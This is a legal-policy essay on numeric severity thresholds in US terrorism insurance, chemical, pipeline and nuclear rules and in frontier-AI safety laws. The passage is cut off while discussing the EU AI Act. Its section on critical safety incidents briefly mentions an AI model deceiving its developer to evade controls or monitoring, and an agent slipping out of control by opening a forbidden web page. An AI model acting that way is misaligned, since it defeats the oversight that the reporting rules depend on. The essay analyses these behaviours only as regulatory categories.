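# Numeric Severity Thresholds in Law: Paying and Reporting After a Disaster, Preventing One in Advance

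## What a severity line is and what it can set in motion

Many laws set a severity line, which is a number of deaths, injuries or dollars of harm at which a legal consequence begins. For example, a government might start sharing insurers' losses, a factory owner might have to notify a federal agency, or a company might have to reduce a danger it has created.

Most of the older severity lines apply after a disaster. Somebody counts the deaths and adds up the costs, and the totals determine who pays or who must report. A rule of this kind is an after-the-event trigger (*ex post*). Since 2025, the US states of California, New York and Illinois have used the same sort of figure in laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws define "catastrophic risk" by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must manage that risk before any harm occurs, which makes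 this an advance duty (*ex ante*). A threshold designed for sorting past disasters may not work for this second purpose, so this section examines its parts to see which ones carry over.

### The parts of a severity line

A working severity line has six parts: the number, what it measures, which harms add up to one event (the aggregation rule), what causal link the law requires, who decides that the harm has reached the line, and what happens once it has. People quote the number, but a legislature can keep the number and still move the line a long way by changing another part.

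Three American laws show how much the parts vary. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, makes the federal government share insurers' losses from terrorism; the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* contains the current wording. Plant operators notify the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, under its regulation *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024). The AI example is California's Senate Bill 53, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

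| Part | Terrorism insurance | Chemical releases | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Insured property and casualty losses | Deaths, inpatient hospital admissions, property damage | Deaths and serious injuries, property damage or loss |
| Number | Over $5 million to certify an act; over $200 million for federal payment | One death, one admission, or $1 million | Over 50 people, or over $1 billion |
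| Aggregation rule | One act for the lower figure; all certified acts in a calendar year for the higher | One release | A "single incident" |
| Causal link | Losses "resulting from" the act | A release "resulting in" the harm | The developer's conduct will "materially contribute" |
| Who decides | The Treasury Secretary | The owner or operator, at first | The developer, at first |
| What follows | Federal money for insurers | A report within eight hours | Mitigation under the developer's own published plan |

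Under the aggregation rule for terrorism, two medium-sized attacks, one in March and one in October, can together release federal money that neither would release alone. The choice of measure matters just as much, because the Act's definition of property and casualty insurance includes workers' compensation but excludes life and health insurance. A death therefore counts toward the total only to the extent that a commercial policy pays for it.

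A law can require a looser or tighter causal link. Under an early State Senate version of New York's AI bill, harm done by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely".

### One event under three laws

Now take an invented event. A tank at a chemical plant empties into the air, a toxic cloud drifts over the neighbouring streets, 12 people die and the damage comes to $40 million. (It is not a disguised version of the real tank failure in Longview, Washington, which killed 11 people in 2026 and which Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, reported.)

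A compensation threshold is a severity line that determines whether anyone pays for losses, and who. The terrorism statute applies only to attacks, so suppose that saboteurs opened the valve to coerce the public, and that commercial insurance covers the full $40 million loss. The loss exceeds the $5 million line, so the Treasury Secretary may certify the attack as terrorism. But it falls below the $200 million line, so the government pays nothing and the insurers bear the whole loss unless other certified attacks in the same year push the total over $200 million. Above that line, each insurer first absorbs a deductible of 20% of its annual premiums, and the government then covers 80% of the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*.

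These figures may change. The program expires at the end of 2027, and the Senate voted on September 28, 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House has passed its own bill, which differs from the Senate's on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). No certified attack has ever triggered the program, so these calculations have never been used in practice.

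A reporting threshold is a severity line that determines whether someone must notify an authority. Under the chemical regulation, the invented release qualifies on both deaths and damage, though one of its 12 deaths would have been enough without any damage. The operator has eight hours to report. Nobody will know the final cost of the damage by then, but an estimate is enough. The operator can correct the report without penalty for 30 days, and for another 60 if it explains the delay. The regulation covers "accidental" releases and defines an accidental release as an "unanticipated emission", which looks wide enough to include the sabotage of this plant if the operator did not expect it.

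The AI law instead contains a prevention trigger, which is a severity line that switches on a duty to reduce a risk or a power to forbid the activity. Suppose the saboteurs had expert-level help from an AI model in turning the tank into a chemical weapon. The harm, 12 deaths and $40 million, would fall well short of the line, which is set at 50 deaths or $1 billion. That would not excuse the model's developer, because California requires large developers to assess beforehand whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and to apply mitigations based on the result. The test is whether there was a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the larger scale. The same cloud might have killed 80 people if the wind had been slower or the nearby school had been in session.

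The duty can also fall on a developer whose model never hurts anyone, because it depends on the estimated risk. Twelve deaths would surely make many people raise that estimate, but the deaths would only be evidence for it. To apply the prevention trigger, somebody has to judge in advance what might happen, rather than find out what did happen, as the compensation and reporting thresholds require.

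### Notation

Write x for the harm that people observe after an event, and s for the severity line. An after-the-event trigger fires when

x ≥ s

In the hypothetical release, x is $40 million in insured losses. That sets off the trigger if s is $5 million but not if s is $200 million. If a law has several measures, each has its own x and s. For the chemical and AI lines, crossing the threshold on any one measure is enough to set off the trigger.

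Small differences in wording change s slightly. The chemical regulation applies to damage "equal to or greater than" $1 million, while harm must exceed the terrorism and AI figures, so s is 51 for people harmed by AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* is off by one when it paraphrases the line as 50 or more people.

An advance duty has no x to work with. In its place there is X, the harm that may follow from an activity, which could turn out to be nothing or could be enormous. Nobody can hold X up against s and see which is bigger. What a developer or regulator can do is judge the probability that X will be at least s, written P(X ≥ s), and compare it with some level p at which that probability matters:

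P(X ≥ s) ≥ p

So the advance duty needs a second number, p, and a judgement of how likely the harm is, whereas the after-the-event trigger needs a count of the harm done. Suppose two evaluators study the same AI model and agree that s is 51 people. One puts the chance of harm on that scale at 1 in 200, the other at 1 in 50,000. If p is 1 in 1,000, the first concludes that the developer must act and the second that it need not. If p is 1 in 100, neither thinks it must act; if p is 1 in a million, both do. The legislatures of all three states specified s, but they used the words "foreseeable and material" instead of specifying p.

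### Coverage thresholds

The AI laws also use large numbers to define categories of models and developers, and these are easy to mistake for severity lines. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

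All three states use these figures. New York's version is in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed in amended form on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's is in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois act kept both figures and takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's act.

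Both figures are coverage thresholds, which use computing power, revenue or spending to decide which developers a law covers. They measure the company and its model, not the amount of harm. A developer over the computing figure with revenue of $400 million must publish a basic report on each new model and notify California of serious incidents, but it does not have to publish a risk plan, as a large developer does. A developer whose biggest model took 10^25 operations has neither obligation, no matter how many people that model might help to kill. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

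Coverage thresholds go out of date quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. New York's early bill covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training frontier models, but the amended act uses revenue instead. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to revisit that definition's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion on its own initiative.

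### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished laws by when their content is decided. With a rule, lawmakers decide it before people act. With a standard, they leave it for a court or agency to decide when it judges what somebody did. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules typically take more work to create, while standards tend to take more work to apply, both for people trying to find out what is allowed and for whoever judges the case later. Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

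In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies that detail. A number in a statute is precise and set in advance, so the whole provision around it tends to look like a rule, but whether it is one depends on how much of the decision the number settles.

In the chemical regulation, the severity line determines almost entirely whether the rule applies. A shift manager can apply "one death or one hospital admission" without a lawyer. The terrorism statute has equally exact figures, but it also leaves a broad judgment to the Treasury Secretary, who must find that the attackers meant to coerce the public or influence the government before any money is paid. The Secretary cannot delegate that finding, and no court can review it.

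The AI line leaves even more undecided. Lawmakers fixed the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in advance, but did not specify how probable a "material" risk is, how much help from a model amounts to a material contribution, or where one incident ends and the next begins. Changing the figure to 40 or 60 people would change few developers' conclusions about their models, because estimates of such risks can easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Many conclusions could change, however, if "material" meant 1 in 100,000 where a developer had taken it to mean 1 in 100.

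California's legislators asked for rule-like coverage thresholds. When the Department of Technology reviews those thresholds, it has to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that tell developers before training whether the law will apply to them. The legislators gave no such instruction for the severity line. Each large developer has to define its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, publish its approach, and follow it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each failure to do so. In Kaplow's terms, the result is closer to a rule than it first appears, because the content is set before anybody acts, although the developer that has to obey the rule also writes it.

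There is a reasonable case for leaving p out of the statute. A defensible figure would be hard to choose because there is no long record of AI disasters to derive it from, and the effort of writing a precise rule is most worthwhile when many people have to apply it often. Only a few companies train models on this scale, and they have the resources to work out what a standard requires. But a standard gets its authoritative meaning when a court or agency judges past conduct, and if that judgement has to wait for the harm, it comes too late for a duty meant to prevent it.

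## Lines that decide who pays after an event

A compensation threshold leaves small losses to victims or their insurers and reserves a special scheme for large ones. Small losses are frequent enough for insurers to price, and a public scheme that handled every small claim would spend much of its budget on paperwork. Large losses can bankrupt an insurer or cause it to leave the market. The threshold also limits public spending, because victims or their insurers bear the losses below it.

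Congress created the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers about $60 billion in current dollars, according to Webel's testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2025). After the attacks, businesses could hardly buy terrorism insurance at any price, and lenders often will not finance a building without it. Congress therefore required insurers to offer the coverage and promised in return to share the worst losses. Insurers pay nothing in advance for that promise. They collected about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and the program has never paid out any money.

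### One attack, calculated

Suppose a certified attack causes $3 billion in insured losses, spread over three insurers. The total exceeds both the $5 million certification line and the $200 million program trigger. Each insurer therefore covers its own losses up to a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance, and the federal government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount.

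| Insurer | Premiums | Loss | Deductible | Federal payment | Insurer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $800 million | $1.2 billion |
| B | $1 billion | $900 million | $200 million | $560 million | $340 million |
| C | $2 billion | $100 million | $400 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Total | | $3 billion | | $1.36 billion | $1.64 billion |

For a loss of this size, the government must then recover 140% of what it paid, here about $1.9 billion, through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. After a medium-sized attack, the government is therefore in effect a lender, repaid by policyholders that include those nowhere near the attack. Recovery stops being mandatory only when insurers' own unreimbursed losses exceed a much higher figure, about $53.3 billion in 2025, and even then the Treasury may choose to recover some of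 the money.

There is also a ceiling of $100 billion in insured losses a year. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above it, so victims bear those losses unless Congress acts.

The $200 million trigger makes little difference to big insurers because, Webel notes, the deductible alone is more than $200 million for roughly the 60 largest. A small insurer, however, can pay less after a larger loss. Suppose an insurer with $100 million in premiums, and so a $20 million deductible, insures all the losses from the year's only certified attack. If the loss is $190 million, the insurer pays all of it. If the loss is $210 million, the government covers 80% of the $190 million above the deductible, and the insurer pays $58 million, which is $132 million less than it would pay for the smaller loss.

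Congress has substantially reduced the public share of these losses without changing the $5 million figure, which would now be nearly $9 million if it had kept pace with consumer prices. The original act had no program trigger. Congress added one in 2005, set at $50 million for 2006, and it reached $200 million in 2020. The deductible rose from 7% of premiums to 20%, and the federal share fell from 90% to 80%. Under the 2003 terms, the attack in the table would have cost the government about $2.2 billion up front instead of $1.36 billion.

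Some of the worst attacks might cause little insured loss, because most commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage, whatever its cause. Workers' compensation is the main exception, because most states require it to cover every source of injury. The program only shares losses that insurers owe, so a chemical attack on a crowded stadium could kill thousands of spectators but produce a modest federal bill.

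### Certification and the Boston Marathon bombing

The Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security before certifying an act of terrorism. Besides being intended to coerce and causing $5 million in losses, the act must be violent or dangerous and cause damage in the United States (or to certain aircraft, ships and diplomatic premises abroad). Treasury's rules now count losses toward the $5 million even when exclusions or deductibles keep insurers from paying them, because the test measures the size of the event.

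The statute sets no deadline for the Secretary to certify an act of terrorism. Seven of the nine parties who commented for the U.S. Department of the Treasury's 2015 study *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* wanted a deadline or thought one reasonable, and their suggestions ranged from under 30 days to 90 days. The department rejected the idea, arguing that investigators may need months to establish a motive and that workers' compensation losses take at least six months to estimate with much confidence. A certification decision is also final, so a Secretary who had to decide early could not correct a mistake when better figures came in.

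Even a rule that supposedly just counts harm is hard to apply soon after an event, because people have claims to settle before anyone knows the total.

The best-known test was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, in which two bombs killed three people and injured more than 260 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Treasury never certified the attack as terrorism under the Act, though most people would call it that. In September 2014, a Treasury spokesperson said only that the Secretary "has not determined that there has been an 'act of terrorism.'"

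The insured losses from the Boston Marathon bombing were almost certainly too small for Treasury to certify the attack. The Massachusetts insurance commissioner counted $1.9 million in property and casualty claims as of April 2014, according to InsureReinsure, while Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* puts the losses at around $2.5 million. Treasury cannot legally certify an attack with losses that small, whatever the attackers intended. Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023) gives the $5 million minimum as the reason Treasury did not certify the bombing. A month later, Insurance Journal reported that the industry and the public had never learned the reason. The two reports are compatible, since Treasury reviewed the bombing internally and announced nothing.

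The injuries were terrible, but much of the cost of treating them would not have counted toward the threshold, because it excludes health insurance. A threshold based on the number of people harmed, like the one in California's AI law, could easily have led to a different result.

Certification would not have brought any federal money to Boston, because the program trigger, then $100 million, was at least 40 times the losses. It would still have affected private insurance claims. Many commercial policies exclude certified acts of terrorism when the customer has declined terrorism coverage, so after certification insurers can reject claims they would otherwise pay. A lawyer quoted by Risk & Insurance called the lack of certification a win for policyholders, particularly small businesses. But it hurt a business owner named Geyer, who had bought terrorism coverage. WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster,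 reported that Geyer's insurer rejected a $9,000 claim because there was no certified act, and that Geyer then cancelled the coverage.

When an attack causes between $5 million and $200 million in losses, certifying it activates the exclusions in insurers' policies but gives insurers no public money, unless other attacks that year push the total over the $200 million trigger. A threshold that Congress set to control federal spending therefore also affects what private policies cover.

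### The 2026 renewal debate

The House and Senate bills to extend the program from the end of 2027 to the end of 2034 set different certification lines. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would have raised the line from $5 million to $25 million and barred the Secretary from certifying an act more than 90 days after publishing a notice about it. The version that passed the House in June, by 373 votes to 15, sets the line at $10 million. It also requires public notice within 30 days of the start of a review, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*.

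The Senate's bill keeps the existing structure and, Hemenway reports, passed by unanimous consent. According to *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, by the real-estate lobby group RER, the House increase would start in 2029, and Congress is widely expected to attach the final text to a larger bill, such as the annual defence authorization.

Doubling the line would save the government little or nothing, because an attack with $8 million in losses is far below the program trigger. The change would mainly benefit businesses without terrorism coverage, whose insurers could no longer use the exclusion after an attack of that size. The notice requirement looks like the more useful reform, since Boston's businesses spent over a year not knowing whether their losses were covered.

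In an opinion article on the renewal, Hermann asks whether certification can work at all for catastrophic cyberterrorism. The worry is fair, because certification depends on a finding about motive, and after a cyberattack the authorities may not know who did it.

### Nuclear accidents: a line that changes the liability rules

Crossing a severity line can also change what victims must prove. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the American system for compensating victims of nuclear accidents, and in 1966 Congress added a category called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". After an ordinary nuclear accident, victims may have to prove negligence, depending largely on the law of the state where it happened. After an extraordinary one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules stop the plant's operator and insurers from arguing that nobody was at fault or that the victim was careless, and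 from relying on some time limits on lawsuits. Victims must still show that the accident caused their injury.

Two tests decide whether an accident qualifies, and it must pass both. The release of radiation beyond the site must be substantial, for example enough to expose somebody outside to a whole-body dose of 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose). There must also be substantial damage outside the site. Part 140 of the Commission's regulations sets several alternative lines for damage:

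- five people dead or in hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury
- $2.5 million in damage to one person, or $5 million in total
- $5,000 in damage to each of 50 or more people, if the total is at least $1 million

The dollar thresholds are met if the damage "has been or will probably be" sustained, so the Commission may use a forecast without waiting for every claim. As with decisions about terrorism, no court can review the Commission's decision.

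The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which began on March 28, 1979, is the most serious accident in U.S. commercial nuclear power history. The Commission decided in 1980 that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The largest dose anyone at the site boundary could have received was under 0.1 rem, about 200 times too small to meet the radiation test.

Families evacuated and businesses closed after the Three Mile Island accident. A 1981 settlement provided $20 million for economic losses and another $5 million for a public health fund. The payment for economic losses alone was four times the $5 million figure in the regulations, so the accident would probably have qualified if the damage test had been the only requirement.

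Classification also affected where people could sue. At the time, a federal court was guaranteed to be able to hear all the claims together only if the accident was an extraordinary occurrence. Three Mile Island was the worst nuclear accident the country had seen, but it fell below that threshold, so many of the cases ended up in state courts. In response, Congress extended federal jurisdiction to every nuclear incident in 1988.

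### Illinois Senate Bill 3444: protection above the line

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered using a severity line to protect AI developers from lawsuits. Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model that occurs without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

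A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessments, when it released the model.

These conditions are not demanding. A developer that was negligent but not reckless would keep its protection. The second condition concerns only what the developer did before release, and the bill does not remove the protection if the developer abandons its protocol a month later. Neither publication requirement applies if the developer foresees no material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

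A developer with a comparable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements for such models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Complying with another state's similar framework would also be enough. The whole act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

Unlike the nuclear line, which makes it easier for victims to win once it is crossed, this one ends their claims against the AI developer. Suppose an AI model materially helps someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 99 people, with no other serious injuries and little property damage, and courts value each death at $5 million. The developer could face claims of up to $495 million, but would face none if a hundredth victim died.

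Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In July, Illinois's governor instead signed a frontier AI bill with a similar name, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which uses a severity line to define a risk that developers have to manage.

### Why liability is weakest for the largest harms

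How much safety Illinois would have given up depends on how well the threat of lawsuits prevents catastrophes. The standard analysis is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It compares making people pay for the harm they cause with telling them in advance what precautions to take.

Liability works better than regulation when a firm understands its risks better than a regulator could. It is also cheaper to run, because courts get involved only when something goes wrong. Regulation works better when the firm could not pay for the harm, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm takes decades to appear or nobody can trace it. Frontier AI has features that favor each approach, because developers know their models better than any agency does but could cause more harm than they can pay for.

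Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. A precaution that costs $400 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. This would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year (1% of $100 billion), so the precaution is well worth the money. But the firm cannot lose more than the $10 billion it has, so the precaution saves its owners an expected $100 million a year (1% of $10 billion), and they won't spend $400 million on it.

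A firm with wealth W that causes harm x pays whichever is smaller. Once x is greater than W, more harm costs the firm nothing. If a second precaution could not prevent the accident but would reduce the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion, it would spare the public $80 billion. The firm would still have no financial reason to take it, because it would go bankrupt either way.

Shavell developed the point in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), where "judgment proof" describes somebody who cannot pay what a court orders. The problem is somewhat milder if the firm is liable only for negligence, because taking the required precaution then removes its liability entirely. In the example, the firm would avoid a 2% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. It would therefore buy a $150 million precaution that it would have skipped if it were liable regardless of fault, but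 it still would not buy the $400 million one.

These arguments support an advance duty for very large harms, but they don't support any particular threshold. The problem begins when the harm exceeds what the injurer can pay, and that amount differs from firm to firm. The firm in the example could pay for a $1 billion loss that would bankrupt a startup, yet the AI laws use the same $1 billion threshold for both.

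Shavell's argument is at best a partial defense of SB 3444. A $10 billion firm could not pay most of the damages for a $100 billion catastrophe, so a defender of the bill could argue that the state loses little by exchanging that liability for published safety protocols. But the bill would also protect the firm from liability for harms between $1 billion and $10 billion, which it could pay for in full. Shavell also argues for regulation by a public authority, whereas under SB 3444 the developer writes its own protocol.

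*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both regulation and liability can be better than relying on either alone. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the prospect of being sued leads unusually dangerous firms to do more than the minimum.

### Insurance mandates and damages for near misses

Lawmakers might instead restore the firm's incentive by requiring it to carry liability insurance. A fair premium for $100 billion of coverage would be about $2 billion a year without the $400 million precaution and $1 billion with it, so the firm would take the precaution and save a net $600 million.

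For this to work, the insurer has to be able to check that the firm takes the precaution, as Shavell stressed in 1986, and somebody has to be willing to sell the policy. Terrorism insurance is a discouraging precedent, since insurers left the market after a $60 billion loss and still mostly exclude nuclear and biological attacks. All US property and casualty insurers together had $1.08 trillion in surplus at the end of 2024, according to Webel, and that surplus backs every policy they have written. A $100 billion policy would commit more than 9% of it to one customer.

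The Price-Anderson Act requires the owner of each large nuclear reactor site to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all such reactors must contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This is far more than most owners could promise alone, and sharing the liability gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. The total would still cover less than a fifth of the damage from a $100 billion disaster.

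The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took, so that the developer pays while it still exists and has money.

Suppose that for every $100 billion catastrophe there are, on average, 20 near misses. The firm could pay only $10 billion of the catastrophe, which leaves $90 billion uncollected. Spreading that amount over the near misses makes the firm pay $4.5 billion for each. The firm now expects to pay $2 billion a year without the precaution and, if the precaution halves near misses as well as catastrophes, $1 billion with it. This restores the firm's full incentive to take the precaution, at least until a few such awards use up its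 money.

American courts would resist awarding punitive damages for the catastrophe that a near miss could have become. If each near miss did $50 million of actual damage, a $4.5 billion award would be 90 times the harm, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. No such award would be possible before a catastrophe that came without any near misses. To set an award, the court would also have to estimate how likely the small accident was to have been an enormous one. A duty imposed in advance requires the same kind of forecast, only earlier.

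## Lines that decide who must report an event

Legislators usually set reporting thresholds far below compensation thresholds because a needless report does little harm. A government that pays for a loss it should have left to insurers can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, while a plant operator who reports a leak that turns out to be trivial wastes an afternoon for a few people. A missing report can do much more harm than a needless one. One leaking valve reveals little on its own, but an agency that hears of six leaks from the same make of valve can warn every plant that uses it.

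Suppose an industry has 100 small leaks a year and each report costs $2,000 in staff time, or $200,000 in total. One report reveals a faulty valve design that had a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $20 million explosion. Fixing the design prevents $1 million of expected damage, which is five times the cost of all the reports, even if the other 99 are useless.

The Chemical Safety Board's reporting thresholds fit this logic. Its damage threshold is $1 million, compared with the $200 million in losses needed to release federal money for terrorism insurers.

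### Pipeline incidents in the United States

The damage threshold for gas pipelines is even lower. Under federal regulations, an operator must report a gas release that kills someone, requires inpatient hospitalization, or causes property damage above a set amount. That amount was $50,000 from 1984 to 2021, when the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration raised it to $122,000 and began adjusting it for inflation. The operator has one hour after confirming the incident to call a national hotline, and 30 days to send a written report.

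The increase roughly restored the threshold's 1984 value. Until then, inflation had made smaller and smaller accidents reportable. That is the safer direction for a reporting threshold to drift, because the agency receives too many reports instead of too few.

The damage figure excludes the value of the escaped gas. When that value was included, a rise in gas prices could make a leak reportable even if a leak of the same size would not have been the year before. Operators now measure lost gas by volume, with a separate reporting threshold of three million cubic feet.

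Some pipeline rules require a report even when there is no injury or damage. Operators of pipelines carrying oil or another hazardous liquid must generally report a spill of five gallons or more. A gas operator must report any event it judges significant, even one below every numerical threshold. Operators must also report some dangerous conditions, such as serious corrosion, before anything has leaked, though many faults that they repair quickly are exempt.

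### China's accident tiers

China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued regulations in 2007 on reporting and investigating workplace accidents. The regulations sort accidents into four tiers, and an accident enters a tier if it meets any one of that tier's measures.

| Tier | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more | The State Council, or a department it authorizes |
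| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan | The provincial government |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan | The city government |
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million yuan | The county government |

The head of the business has one hour to report to the local authorities, and each level of government has two hours to pass the report up. The lowest tier has no minimum, so the numbers mostly determine how far up the report goes and who investigates, not whether anyone has to report.

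This arrangement works well when early information is uncertain. A manager who knows only that a roof has collapsed can report the collapse, and officials can determine the tier as the count comes in. If more victims die within 30 days (seven for road accidents and fires) and the accident moves up a tier, the higher level of government may open its own investigation. The American terrorism program does not allow a similar review, because certification decisions are final.

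The steps between tiers are steep, however. A 30th death brings in investigators from Beijing, which gives local officials a motive to undercount.

### The critical safety incident

California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute (reproduced by AGORA) lists four kinds of incident. New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, uses the same list but removes some of the conditions.

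| Incident | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Depends on the line of more than 50 people or $1 billion | The same |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
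| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Requires no harm, but must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The same |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. If a spy copied all the weights of the most capable model in existence, the three state laws would require the developer to report the theft only if somebody got hurt. The harm might come years later and in another country, and the developer would have little chance of tracing it to the theft.

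Harm from a catastrophic risk is the only item for which the severity line works as an ordinary reporting trigger, applied after the event. On the natural reading, the risk materializes only once the harm has crossed that line, and by then the government will already have learned of it from the news.

In the invented chemical attack described earlier, saboteurs kill 12 people with expert help from an AI model. The plant's operator must report within hours, but the AI developer apparently has no duty to report. The harm is too small to count as a catastrophic risk that materialized, nobody stole the weights, and the model did what its users asked, so the developer did not obviously lose control of it. The statute does not state that a catastrophic risk materializes whenever the feared scenario happens, even if fewer people die than expected, though one could argue for that reading.

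Deception is the one item that requires no harm, but it still depends on the severity line s. The incident has to demonstrate an increase in P(X ≥ s), the chance of harm at or above that line. A developer must therefore forecast harm before it knows whether it has to report, and the statute leaves unclear what would count as an increase. Suppose that after an incident an evaluator raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The estimate is ten times higher but still small. The model may also have been just as dangerous before the incident, in which case the evaluator has learned more about the risk but the risk itself hasn't changed.

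These definitions fit poorly with the legislature's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted public authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks" and to be able to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Yet a developer that discovers such a danger does not have to report it as an incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies need not tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk.

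About every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This could alert the state to a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, but developers are summarizing their own assessments and could leave out an accident they considered unimportant.

### Deadlines

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

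New York and Illinois both allow 72 hours, and New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Under the New York State Senate's text, the reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A developer in California could argue that it was still investigating and had not yet "discovered" anything, but that argument would be harder to make in New York.

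The FRONTIER Act bill also combines a 72-hour reporting deadline with a reasonable-belief test, and it treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. But neither the bill nor California's statute defines "loss of control". Without the injury requirement, a developer would have to decide whether an agent that opened a forbidden web page had escaped its control, and a cautious developer might report hundreds of such cases. The Under Secretary of Commerce, who would receive the reports, could sort through short ones fairly easily, but developers would need some guidance on what the term covers.

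### The European Union's serious incident

The EU's AI Act does not set a number. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

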